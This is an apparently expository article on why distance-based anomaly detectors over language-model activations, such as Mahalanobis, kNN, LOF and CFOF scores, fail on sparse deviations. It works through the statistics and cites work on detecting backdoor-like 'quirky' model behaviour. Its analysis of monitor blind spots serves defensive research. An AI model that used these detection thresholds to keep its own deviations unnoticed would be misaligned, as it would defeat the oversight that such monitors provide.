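# Why distance-based detectors miss sparse deviations in high-dimensional activation spaces

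## What do distance-based detectors measure, and what is a sparse deviation?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that differ from most of the data. In a neural network, a detector can use the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally, instead of the input text or image. It learns what activations look like on trusted inputs, then flags later inputs whose activations lie far from those. The aim is to detect unwanted behaviour by a language model, or a user's new way around its safeguards, without anyone having to describe the problem beforehand.

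There are thousands of these numbers, and an abnormality may change only a few of them. A score that adds up differences over all of them also includes a lot of ordinary variation, which can hide the abnormality.

### Activation vectors and trusted data

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token. This list is called the activation vector, and it represents a point in a d-dimensional space. Detectors usually read the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector with which it enters the network) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its output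 to it.

Small models have a residual stream of a few hundred dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 4,096 dimensions for the model with 8 billion parameters, 8,192 for 70 billion and 16,384 for 405 billion. Much of the experimental work uses models of about 8 billion parameters, so d = 4,096 is a useful reference value.

In the one-class setting, a detector learns only from trusted data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) adopts this setting because a classifier trained on known attacks may fail on attacks that appear after its training. The detector uses the trusted data to build a score s(x) that should be large for atypical inputs, and it flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold. The threshold can also be set from trusted data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scores every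 reference point, sorts the scores in ascending order, and takes the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold, where n is the number of points and α is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 10,000 points and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest score.

Trusted data can cover only a narrow range of normal inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of sixteen "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" one. Their trusted data held only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test data held hard questions with other names of both kinds. Even the normal test inputs therefore differed from the trusted data in difficulty, wording and name, and distance from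 the trusted data reflects these differences as well as the faulty rule. The paper also tests an "offline" version in which the detector can use unlabelled test data, so only its "online" version is strictly one-class.

### Four distance-based scores

The plainest score is the Euclidean distance from the mean μ of the trusted activations. Its weakness is that directions with a wide natural spread dominate it. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together:

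$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The formula is easier to read in a second form, which Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use to study image classifiers. Take the principal components of the trusted data, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. Let $y_i$ be the offset of x from the mean along direction i, and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the trusted data in that direction. Then

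$$D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

An offset of 3 adds 9 to the sum along a direction with standard deviation 1, but only 0.09 along a direction with standard deviation 10. For normal inputs each term averages 1, so at width 4,096 the sum averages 4,096. Whether a detector can notice an extra 9 depends on how much the sum varies from one normal input to the next.

Some work reports a likelihood in place of a distance. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 768-dimensional activations of three older language models and scored each token by its negative log-likelihood. Writing out the Gaussian density gives

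$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} D^2(x) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$$

The last two terms are the same for every x, so the negative log-likelihood is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The two scores therefore rank any set of activation vectors identically and miss the same deviations.

A single Gaussian fits poorly if the trusted data form several clumps, say computer code in one region and small talk in another. A Gaussian mixture model has m components, each with its own mean, covariance and weight $\pi_j$ (the weights add up to 1), and its score is the negative log-likelihood under the mixture:

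$$s_{\mathrm{GMM}}(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

With m = 1, this is the previous score. When the components are far apart, one of them dominates the sum at any given point, and the score is close to half the squared Mahalanobis distance to that component, plus a term that depends on its weight and volume.

The kNN score needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It is the distance from the test point to the k-th closest trusted point $x_{(k)}$:

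$$r_k(x) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Sun, Ming and colleagues applied the old idea of nearest-neighbor distance to the features of deep image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They first rescaled every vector to length 1, so that only its direction mattered. For a classifier of small images, they used the distance to the 50th nearest neighbor (k = 50). One advantage of this method is that it doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable. The squared distance is still a sum of d squared differences, one for each coordinate.

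The local outlier factor, or LOF, deals with trusted data of uneven density. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, illustrate the need with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. The stray point is nearer to its neighbours than points in the loose cluster are to theirs, so any distance threshold low enough to flag it flags the loose cluster as well. LOF compares densities instead. Call the distance from a point o to its own k-th neighbour k-dist(o). The reachability distance of p from o is the ordinary distance between them, d(p, o), but never less than k-dist(o), which smooths out noise at close range:

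$$\mathrm{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{\,k\text{-dist}(o),\; d(p,o)\,\}$$

The local reachability density lrd(p) is 1 divided by the average reachability distance of p from its k nearest neighbours, a set written $N_k(p)$. LOF then divides the neighbours' densities by the density at p and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(p)}$$

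The value is near 1 deep inside a cluster. A value of 3 means that p's surroundings are about a third as dense as those of its neighbours.

LOF is "local" because it compares a point only with nearby trusted points, but it computes every distance over all d coordinates. This makes it a global detector, like the other three scores. A feature-selective detector scores only some coordinates or directions, or determines its score from the most extreme ones.

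The number of dimensions depends on the detector's input, which need not be raw activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) computes the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of probes (small classifiers that read a layer's activations). With one probe per layer, each input is represented by a few dozen numbers instead of thousands.

### What makes a deviation sparse

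Write the activation vector of an abnormal input as

$$x = x_0 + \delta$$

where $x_0$ is a vector of the normal kind and δ is the shift that the abnormality causes. The deviation is sparse if δ has only s non-zero entries and s is much smaller than d: 5 entries out of 4,096, for instance.

This definition is incomplete without a choice of coordinates. The stored entries of a residual-stream vector are not a natural choice because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A shift with a single non-zero entry before such a rotation will generally have thousands after it.

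Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so the kNN and LOF scores do not change. The Mahalanobis distance also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the mean and covariance are recomputed in the new coordinates. A global score is therefore the same whether the chosen basis makes the deviation sparse or spreads it over every entry. Sparsity helps only a detector that works in the coordinates where the deviation is sparse.

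The leading candidates for such coordinates are features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable patterns. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a linear combination of neuron activations.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, an encoder computes the feature values $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector as $\hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$. Training minimises the average of

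$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over the trusted data. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the feature values, and it drives most of them to exactly zero. For some of their models the activation vector has 4,096 entries and the dictionary about 16,384 features, of which around 100 are active on a typical input. Other SAEs do without the penalty and simply keep the k largest feature values.

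Whether a change is sparse depends on the basis, as the decoder shows. Raising one feature by an amount a moves the rebuilt activation vector by a times that feature's column of $W_D$. The column has 4,096 entries, and nothing in the training objective pushes them towards zero, because the penalty applies to z. Suppose the column has length 1 and its entries are all equal in size. Each entry is then 1/64 in size, so raising the feature by 6.4 moves every coordinate of the residual stream by 0.1. A change to one feature is then a small change to all 4,096 neuron coordinates. Encoding the shifted vector again may also change a few related features, because 16,384 feature directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Whether real abnormalities are sparse in an SAE's dictionary is an empirical question.

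### How to measure a detector

Fitting a distance-based detector uses no anomalies, but evaluating it requires labeled ones. The two standard metrics are AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detection rate is the share of anomalies flagged, and the FPR is the share of normal inputs flagged.

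Suppose a test has 20 normal inputs and 5 anomalies. Two anomalies score above all 20 normal inputs, and the other three score above 18, 17 and 15 of them. There are 100 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input, and the anomaly scores higher in 20 + 20 + 18 + 17 + 15 = 90 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. An FPR of 5% allows one false alarm among the 20 normal inputs, so the threshold is the second-highest normal score. Only two of the five anomalies score above it, a detection rate of 40%.

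Real detectors show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance on LLaMA3-8B has an AUROC of 0.913 but detects 40.9% of unsafe inputs at a 5% FPR, with both figures averaged over three categories of unsafe input. Which figure matters more depends on the use. A monitor that processes a million normal inputs a day raises 50,000 false alarms even at a 5% FPR, so its operators will care mostly about the detection rate at low FPRs, while AUROC averages over all FPRs.

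Fields differ in which class they call positive. Sun and colleagues use normal inputs, so their "FPR95" is the share of anomalies the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. This equals 100% minus the detection rate at 5% FPR when anomalies are the positive class. Their average FPR95 of 29.15% for the kNN score on one image classifier is therefore a detection rate of 70.85%.

### Three ways to miss a sparse deviation

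"High dimension", a common explanation for missed anomalies, covers at least three causes that need different remedies.

The best-known effect of high dimension is the concentration of distances. As the dimension d grows, the differences between the distances separating random points become small relative to the distances themselves, so the nearest trusted point is almost as far away as the farthest. If this happens with activations, ranking them by distance might provide little information.

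Swamping occurs in the sum of 4,096 terms above because the deviation affects only a few terms, and the variation in the rest hides it. It can happen even if the detector has the exact mean and covariance of normal activations, so more trusted data would not prevent it.

Mahalanobis distance can also fail because there is too little data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 4,096 vectors or fewer has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed whether or not the deviation is sparse. Johnston and colleagues had a similar shortage with one of their offline scores, and projected the data onto the directions in which the trusted set varied. How much data is enough depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that their Gaussian stopped improving at about 1,000 sentences, which at 15 tokens each is roughly 20 vectors for each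 of their 768 dimensions.

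## Does the concentration of distances by itself make outliers invisible?

Concentration of distances is one aspect of the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase that Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) trace to Bellman in 1961 and that now covers many difficulties with high-dimensional data. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) gave the standard theorem on concentration in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. They were studying database searches for the stored point closest to a user's query point.

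### The theorem and its condition

Take n data points and a query point chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a random data point, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of the n distances. Beyer and colleagues proved that if, for some fixed p > 0,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^p}{\mathbb{E}[D^p]}\right)=0, \quad\text{then}\quad \frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\to 0 \text{ in probability.}$$

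The condition is that the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average. The ratio inside the variance has mean 1, so as its variance approaches 0, the ratio is almost certainly close to 1. Because n stays fixed while d grows, this holds for all n distances at once, including the smallest and the largest.

Distances concentrate, for example, when every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The difference between two points in one coordinate then has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Summing over d coordinates gives a squared distance with mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The standard deviation grows more slowly than the mean because independent fluctuations partly cancel, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(2/d), which shrinks as d grows.

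| d | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Ratio | Range of the middle 99.7% of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 45% | 1.8 to 7.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 28.3 | 14% | 11.2 to 17.2 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 181 | 2.2% | 87.5 to 93.5 |

The range in the last column is about 6 wide at every d, but the distances grow with d. The top of the range is therefore more than four times the bottom at d = 10 and only 7% above it at d = 4,096.

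Most of the contrast between near and far points is lost by 20 dimensions. Beyer and colleagues ran 1,000 queries against a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was four times as far. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each described by 64 numbers derived from its colours. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one.

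### Changing the norm

Euclidean distance is one member of a family, the $L_p$ norms:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d |x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Euclidean distance uses the exponent p = 2, and Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences, uses p = 1. In a 2000 paper, Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim concluded that 1 and 2 were the only useful whole-number exponents. Their 2001 paper, *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied exponents between 0 and 1. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, summarise the 2001 paper as giving evidence that smaller exponents do better in high dimension.

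A derivation by Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, helps to explain both findings, and also how little the choice of norm can achieve. They take points with coordinates spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and measure distances from the origin. The expected gap between two such distances scales as $d^{1/p-1/2}$. It therefore grows with d for Manhattan distance, stays constant for Euclidean distance and shrinks for p = 3 and above. But the distances themselves scale as $d^{1/p}$, so the gap relative to the distance falls as 1/√d whatever the exponent:

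$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|D_1-D_2|}{D}\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi d\,(2p+1)}}$$

Moving from p = 2 to p = 1 multiplies this by √(5/3), or about 1.3. Even lowering p close to 0 would multiply it by no more than √5, or about 2.2. Going from 10 coordinates to 4,096 divides it by about 20.

A small exponent makes sparse deviations harder to detect, even when it increases the contrast between ordinary distances, because it shrinks large differences more than small ones. If one of 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates shifts by 10 standard deviations, the sum of squared offsets from the mean rises by 1.1 times its own standard deviation. With p = 1/2, the sum of the square roots of the absolute offsets rises by only 0.1 times its standard deviation.

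### From nearest neighbours to outliers

The theorem concerns the distances from one query to many data points, whereas an anomaly detector compares the scores of different test points. The trusted points can all be almost equally far from a normal input, and almost equally far from an anomaly, while being clearly farther from the anomaly than from the normal input.

In the same Gaussian data, an anomaly that shifts by half a standard deviation in every coordinate would go unnoticed in any single one. At d = 4,096, the typical distance to a trusted point is 90.5 for a normal input and 96 for the anomaly. This difference of 5.5 stands out because both sets of distances are highly concentrated.

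The same thing happens with distance from the mean. For normal inputs the squared distance averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). A shift of a in every coordinate adds $a^2 d$ on average, which in units of that standard deviation is

$$\frac{a^2 d}{\sqrt{2d}}=a^2\sqrt{d/2}$$

With a = 0.5, this comes to 0.56 standard deviations at d = 10, 1.8 at d = 100 and 11.3 at d = 4,096, so the anomaly becomes easier to detect as concentration gets worse. But if the half-deviation shift affects only ten coordinates, it adds 2.5 to the expected squared distance at any width, which is only 0.03 standard deviations at d = 4,096. The normal data, and hence the amount of concentration, are the same in both cases, but the number of coordinates that carry information about the anomaly differs.

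In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) concluded from simulations of 100,000 points that concentration "per se is not the main problem". In one series, they placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every dimension, and it became more pronounced as they added dimensions. In another, they kept 100 dimensions and varied how many were relevant, drawing the outlier's remaining coordinates from the same distribution as those of the other points. These irrelevant dimensions could mask the outlier.

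Houle and colleagues had tested the same distinction on a related task. They generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with between 10 and 640 dimensions, and checked whether ranking by distance put members of a point's own cluster first. Every attribute helped to define the clusters in one series, while in another only the first ten did and the rest were uniform noise. The contrast between nearest and farthest points shrank in both series as dimensions were added. At 640 dimensions, the clusters in the first series were still easy to separate, but the average AUROC in the second was below 0.6. The experiment measured how well distance retrieves similar points, not how well it detects outliers, but the same mechanism applies to outlier detection because a kNN score also depends on whether distance reflects a real difference between points.

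Concentration does cause some problems. Zimek and colleagues point out that scores can rank outliers well and still look nearly identical, so choosing a cut-off by eye, or reusing one from a space with a different dimension, may be hopeless. A threshold taken from the sorted scores of trusted data avoids most of this because it depends only on their order, as does AUROC. Low numerical precision can also cause problems, because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent distances near 90 only in steps of 0.5, which is half their standard deviation in the example above.

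### When distances keep their contrast

Real data often violate the theorem's condition, partly because they form clusters. If the clusters are well separated and the query falls inside one, that cluster is clearly nearer than the others, even though the points within it may be hard to tell apart by distance. Houle and colleagues examined three real datasets with 64 to 649 attributes, two of handwritten digits and one of photographed objects. Distances within classes overlapped only modestly with distances between classes.

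Beyer and colleagues note that when the query need not fall in any cluster, the theorem applies to the choice of the nearest cluster, which may be as arbitrary as the choice of the nearest point was. An anomaly may well be such a query, so a detector that fits a separate Gaussian to each cluster could assign it to one of them more or less at random. The distance to that cluster can still be unusually large, for the reason given above.

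Correlation between coordinates can keep distances from concentrating, but it does not always do so. If all coordinates are copies of one another, the points lie on a line, and adding more copies doesn't change the ratios between distances. Beyer and colleagues also generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the ratio of farthest to nearest distance behaved as it does in one or two dimensions. But in another of their simulations, every coordinate was correlated with every other, and distances still concentrated almost exactly as they do for independent uniform coordinates. Each coordinate was half the previous one plus fresh noise, so the correlation roughly halved with each step and was about 0.001 after ten, which left many nearly independent directions.

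The relevant quantity is thus the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. Von Brünken and Zimek likewise write that it explains concentration better than the number of attributes does.

Unequal variances can produce much the same effect without confining the data to a plane. For independent Gaussian directions with variances $\lambda_i$, the earlier calculation gives

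$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of squared distance}}{\text{mean squared distance}}=\frac{\sqrt{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

One of Beyer and colleagues' examples has $\lambda_i = 1/i$, so the hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. They show that distances still concentrate as d grows without bound, but they do so slowly. At d = 4,096 the formula gives 20%, against 2.2% for equal variances. The data have an effective dimension of 48 in the sense that 48 directions of equal variance would give the same 20%. Whether a transformer's Euclidean distances concentrate therefore depends more on the variances of its activations than on its width.

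A low effective dimension can preserve contrast in a Euclidean kNN score without preserving it in the Mahalanobis distance computed on the same activations. Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to variance 1, so all 4,096 directions count equally again, and the relative spread of the squared score returns to 2.2% for Gaussian data.

### Correct neighbours despite concentration

In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) argue that contrast is the wrong way to judge whether distances are informative. They treat each observed point as a true point plus random noise in every coordinate, and call distances meaningful if the noisy points have the same neighbours as the true ones.

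Their basic case has three true points x, y and z, with y closer to x than z is. Noise can reverse this order. When d is large and no single coordinate dominates, the probability that y still appears closer depends on the difference between the true squared distances, $\lVert x-z\rVert^2-\lVert x-y\rVert^2$. If this difference grows more slowly than √d, the probability tends to 1/2, so which point appears closer becomes random. If it grows faster than √d and the coordinate differences stay bounded, the probability tends to 1.

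The rule is easiest to check when x and y coincide. Write S for the true squared distance between x and z, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Their formula then reduces to

$$P(y \text{ appears closer than } z)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{12d+8S}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Let z differ from x by 3 in each of five coordinates, so that S = 45. At d = 4,096 the probability is 0.58, and it falls towards 0.5 as more noisy coordinates are added. With S = 640, it is 0.997. Yet the typical observed distances in that second case are 90.5 from x to y and 94.0 from x to z, a difference of less than 4%.

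Both sets of distances here would score as heavily concentrated on a measure of contrast, although one is almost useless and the other is almost always right. Vandaele and colleagues conclude that concentration cannot be used to identify which distances are meaningful, and that neighbours can remain correct even when noise makes up most of the distance between points. Their theorem assumes that noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate. Activations may not satisfy this assumption, so the √d boundary helps explain the mechanism but may not apply directly as a threshold for a language model.

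### Which outlier scores concentrate

Outlier scores computed from distances can concentrate too. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) defines this concentration formally and proves that it occurs in the classical distance-based and density-based scores as dimension grows, whether the dataset is fixed or growing and whether k is fixed or varying. Dividing one density by another, as LOF does, doesn't prevent it, because when all reachability distances are nearly equal, the densities are too, and every ratio approaches 1.

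How quickly distances concentrate depends on the data's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and 1, the minimum, for a fair coin toss. At that minimum there are no outliers, so every score must concentrate. Heavier tails slow the concentration.

A kNN score depends on the distance from a point $x$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour. Angiulli's alternative reverses the search and counts how many other points have $x$ among their own $k$ nearest neighbours, a number written $N_k(x)$. An isolated point should have a low $N_k(x)$.

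Using this count directly is complicated by another high-dimensional effect, called hubness. In low dimensions, most points appear on a similar number of nearest-neighbour lists. As dimension increases, a few points, the hubs, appear on very many lists, while many others appear on few or none. Zimek and colleagues credit this finding to Radovanović and colleagues. Hubs arise partly because a point slightly nearer the centre of the data is slightly nearer to almost every other point, and when distances differ so little, that small difference is enough to put it on many lists.

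Anti-hubs, the neglected points, are the bigger problem for an anomaly detector. They can be far from most other points, and so receive high kNN scores, without being unusual in any interesting way. A detector that flags points with a low $N_k$ would raise many false alarms. It is debatable how general the problem is. Zimek and colleagues cite later work which found that hubness can be absent in high-dimensional data and present in low-dimensional data.

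Angiulli's score, the Concentration Free Outlier Factor or CFOF, fixes the number of lists and lets their length vary. Choose a fraction ρ of the dataset. The score is the shortest list length m, as a share of the n points, at which x appears on the lists of at least ρn points:

$$\mathrm{CFOF}(x)=\frac{m}{n},\quad\text{with } m \text{ the smallest whole number for which } N_m(x)\ge \rho n$$

In Angiulli's illustration of CFOF, there are 14 points, and a point must appear on three nearest-neighbour lists, counting its own. The most isolated point appears on only two lists when each has nine entries. It appears on a third when each has ten, so its score is 10/14, or 0.71. The calculation uses only the order of the distances, so it still works when they differ by only a few per cent. Angiulli proves that CFOF scores stay spread out in any number of dimensions as long as the kurtosis exceeds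 1. He also finds that the highest scores always belong to a small fraction of the data, which avoids the false alarms caused by hubness.

None of this makes a sparse deviation detectable. Angiulli shows that in high dimension, a point's CFOF score depends on ρ, the kurtosis of the data, and how many standard deviations the point's squared distance from the mean is above or below the average squared distance. With 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, moving five of them by 3 standard deviations each raises this standardized distance by only 0.5 on average. Many ordinary inputs differ from one another by more than that, so the anomaly's CFOF score still falls among theirs.

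## How large must a sparse deviation be before a global score notices it?

Suppose the d coordinates of a normal activation vector are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector has the exact mean and covariance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the squared length of the vector:

$$D^2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2$$

The terms are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. At d = 4,096 its standard deviation is 90.5.

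An anomaly adds a shift δ to a normal vector $x_0$. Write δ² for the sum of the squares of the shift's entries. Then

$$\lVert x_0+\delta\rVert^2=\lVert x_0\rVert^2+2\,x_0\cdot\delta+\delta^2$$

The middle term averages zero, because the normal part of the vector is as likely to point against the shift as along it, and its variance is 4δ². Anomalies therefore have a mean score of d + δ² and a variance of 2d + 4δ². Subtracting the score of a random normal input from that of a random anomaly gives a difference with mean δ² and variance 4d + 4δ². For large d this difference is close to Gaussian, so

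$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d+4\delta^2}}\right)$$

### One coordinate, five standard deviations

Suppose an anomaly shifts a single coordinate by five standard deviations. Only about one normal value in 1.7 million lies that far from its mean. Even with 4,096 coordinates, only about one normal input in 430 has any coordinate that extreme, so tests that look at the largest coordinates do much better on this example than a global score.

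The global score rises by only 25 on average, or 0.28 of its standard deviation, and the AUROC is 0.58. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is 4,246, well above the anomalies' mean score of 4,121, so the detector catches only about 9% of them. A flag therefore raises the odds that an input is anomalous by a factor of only 1.7.

With 16 coordinates, the same shift is easy to detect. The threshold is 26.3 and anomalies average 41.

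| d | Standard deviation of normal scores | Caught at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.7 | 91% | 0.98 |
| 256 | 22.6 | 29% | 0.77 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 16% | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 9% | 0.58 |
| 16,384 | 181 | 7% | 0.54 |

The anomaly is the same in every row. The only change is the number of other coordinates whose ordinary variation enters the sum.

If a detector could score the same input with and without the anomaly, the contribution of the other coordinates would cancel. This would leave a difference of 25 with a standard deviation of 10, so the score would rise in more than 99% of cases. A monitor receives only one version of each input, but some evaluations supply both. Li and colleagues tested their Gaussian scores on 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. Their best model gave the unacceptable sentence the higher score in 83% of pairs. Much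 of the ordinary variation cancels within such a pair, so we can't infer from this accuracy how many unacceptable sentences a single threshold would catch.

To catch half of the anomalies at a 5% FPR, their average score has to reach the threshold, which lies about 1.645 standard deviations above the normal mean. This requires

$$\delta^2\approx1.645\,\sqrt{2d}$$

At d = 4,096 this gives δ² = 149, a shift of about 12.2 standard deviations if it is all in one coordinate. The corresponding AUROC is 0.87. Because δ² grows with the square root of d, the shift grows with the fourth root, so doubling d raises it by 19%. The shift is about 8.0 standard deviations at d = 768 and 17.3 at d = 16,384.

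Detection improves quickly around that point. At d = 4,096, the width of an 8-billion-parameter model, the detector catches 29% of ten-standard-deviation shifts, 78% at fifteen and 99% at twenty. At this width, a global detector therefore still catches sparse deviations, but only when they move a coordinate far outside the range of normal data.

Heavier tails raise the required shift. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the variance of the sum of squared coordinates is d(κ − 1), which equals 2d for a Gaussian. With a kurtosis of 9, the value for an exponential distribution, the standard deviation of normal scores doubles and the required shift at d = 4,096 rises from 12.2 to about 17.3. Unequal variances across coordinates also affect the required shift if the score doesn't rescale them.

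### Many small shifts look the same as one large one

The score depends on the shift only through δ². A shift of 5 in one coordinate, of 1 in each of 25 coordinates, or of 0.078 in each of 4,096 coordinates gives δ² = 25. All three produce the same distribution of scores, because a rotation turns any of them into any other. A person checking the coordinates one by one would spot the first shift immediately but would miss the last.

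A global score depends on the total deviation, however many coordinates it is spread across. Sparse deviations are harder to detect only because their totals tend to be small. If *s* coordinates each shift by *a* standard deviations, then δ² = *sa*². At *d* = 4,096, detecting half of such anomalies requires about 17 coordinates shifted by three standard deviations each, or 149 shifted by one. Seventeen coordinates are only 0.4% of the vector, so in this model the Mahalanobis distance would detect a sparse abnormality that strongly shifts a few dozen coordinates.

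Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, model data in which a fraction $d^{-\beta}$ of d independent Gaussian coordinates has a shifted mean, with β between 1/2 and 1. About $d^{1-\beta}$ coordinates are then shifted, which is fewer than √d, and they observe that so few cannot be detected in a sum of order d. They prove this for Fisher's method of combining significance tests. It converts each coordinate into a p-value (the probability of a value at least that high in normal data) and adds up the logarithms. Even if the shifts are as large as √(2 log d), roughly the largest value among d normal coordinates, Fisher's method cannot separate anomalous from normal data as d grows to infinity.

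The same argument applies to both Fisher's sum and the Mahalanobis distance. With β = 3/4 and the largest allowed shift, δ² is $2d^{1/4}\log d$, and its ratio to √(2d) goes to zero as d grows. The ratio falls slowly, though. At d = 4,096, eight coordinates are shifted by 4.1 standard deviations each, and the squared Mahalanobis distance still detects a little over 40% of such anomalies at a 5% FPR. At a million coordinates, it detects about 15%.

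### Why a change of basis doesn't help

An invertible linear change of basis does not change the Mahalanobis distance, so computing the distance in a basis where the deviation is sparse does not improve detection.

The problem goes beyond this particular formula. Hotelling's T², a classical statistic for testing whether the mean of a multivariate Gaussian sample equals a given value, is built like the Mahalanobis distance. For N observations with mean $\bar{x}$, and with the reference value at zero, it is proportional to

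$$T^2\propto N\,\bar{x}^\top S^{-1}\bar{x}$$

where S is the covariance matrix estimated from the sample. As Perlman (2019) explains in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's $T^2$-test*, T² is the "maximal invariant" under invertible linear maps. This means that any test that reaches the same verdict in every basis has to be a function of T². Its power (the probability that it detects a real deviation) depends only on the Mahalanobis size of the deviation, the number of variables and the sample size. Among all the tests with this invariance, T² is the most powerful. A cleverer formula that still treats every basis alike therefore cannot do better.

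The same is true of a single activation vector when the covariance is known. Once the vector is rescaled to unit variances, a score that does not depend on the choice of axes can depend only on the vector's length.

A test can do better only if it gives some coordinates more weight than others. Perlman became interested in this after advising a web-page designer who had measured about 20 physiological variables on about 100 people. T² over all the variables showed a significant difference between two page designs, but the designer wanted a test on only one or two variables, which would be easier to interpret. Perlman asked how much power the smaller test would lose, and found cases in which it lost none. In the simplest case, with two variables, three observations and a large deviation in only one variable, a single-variable test at the 5% level has more power than T² unless the correlation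 between the variables exceeds 0.987 in absolute value. With more variables, and only two more observations than variables, testing the best pair had more power than testing all the variables in a substantial part of the cases he examined.

Perlman calls this evidence "fragmentary and incomplete". The samples are tiny, so T² also suffers from a poor covariance estimate, and the comparison assumes that we already know which variables to test. The full T² test is also admissible, which means that no other test with the same false-positive rate is at least as powerful against every deviation and more powerful against some. A detector that uses only a few chosen coordinates must do worse on some abnormalities, most obviously those that don't affect the chosen coordinates. Whether to select coordinates therefore depends on which abnormalities are likely.

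### What an estimated covariance costs

So far we have assumed that the detector uses the exact covariance. In practice it estimates the covariance from N trusted vectors, and the estimation error makes swamping worse.

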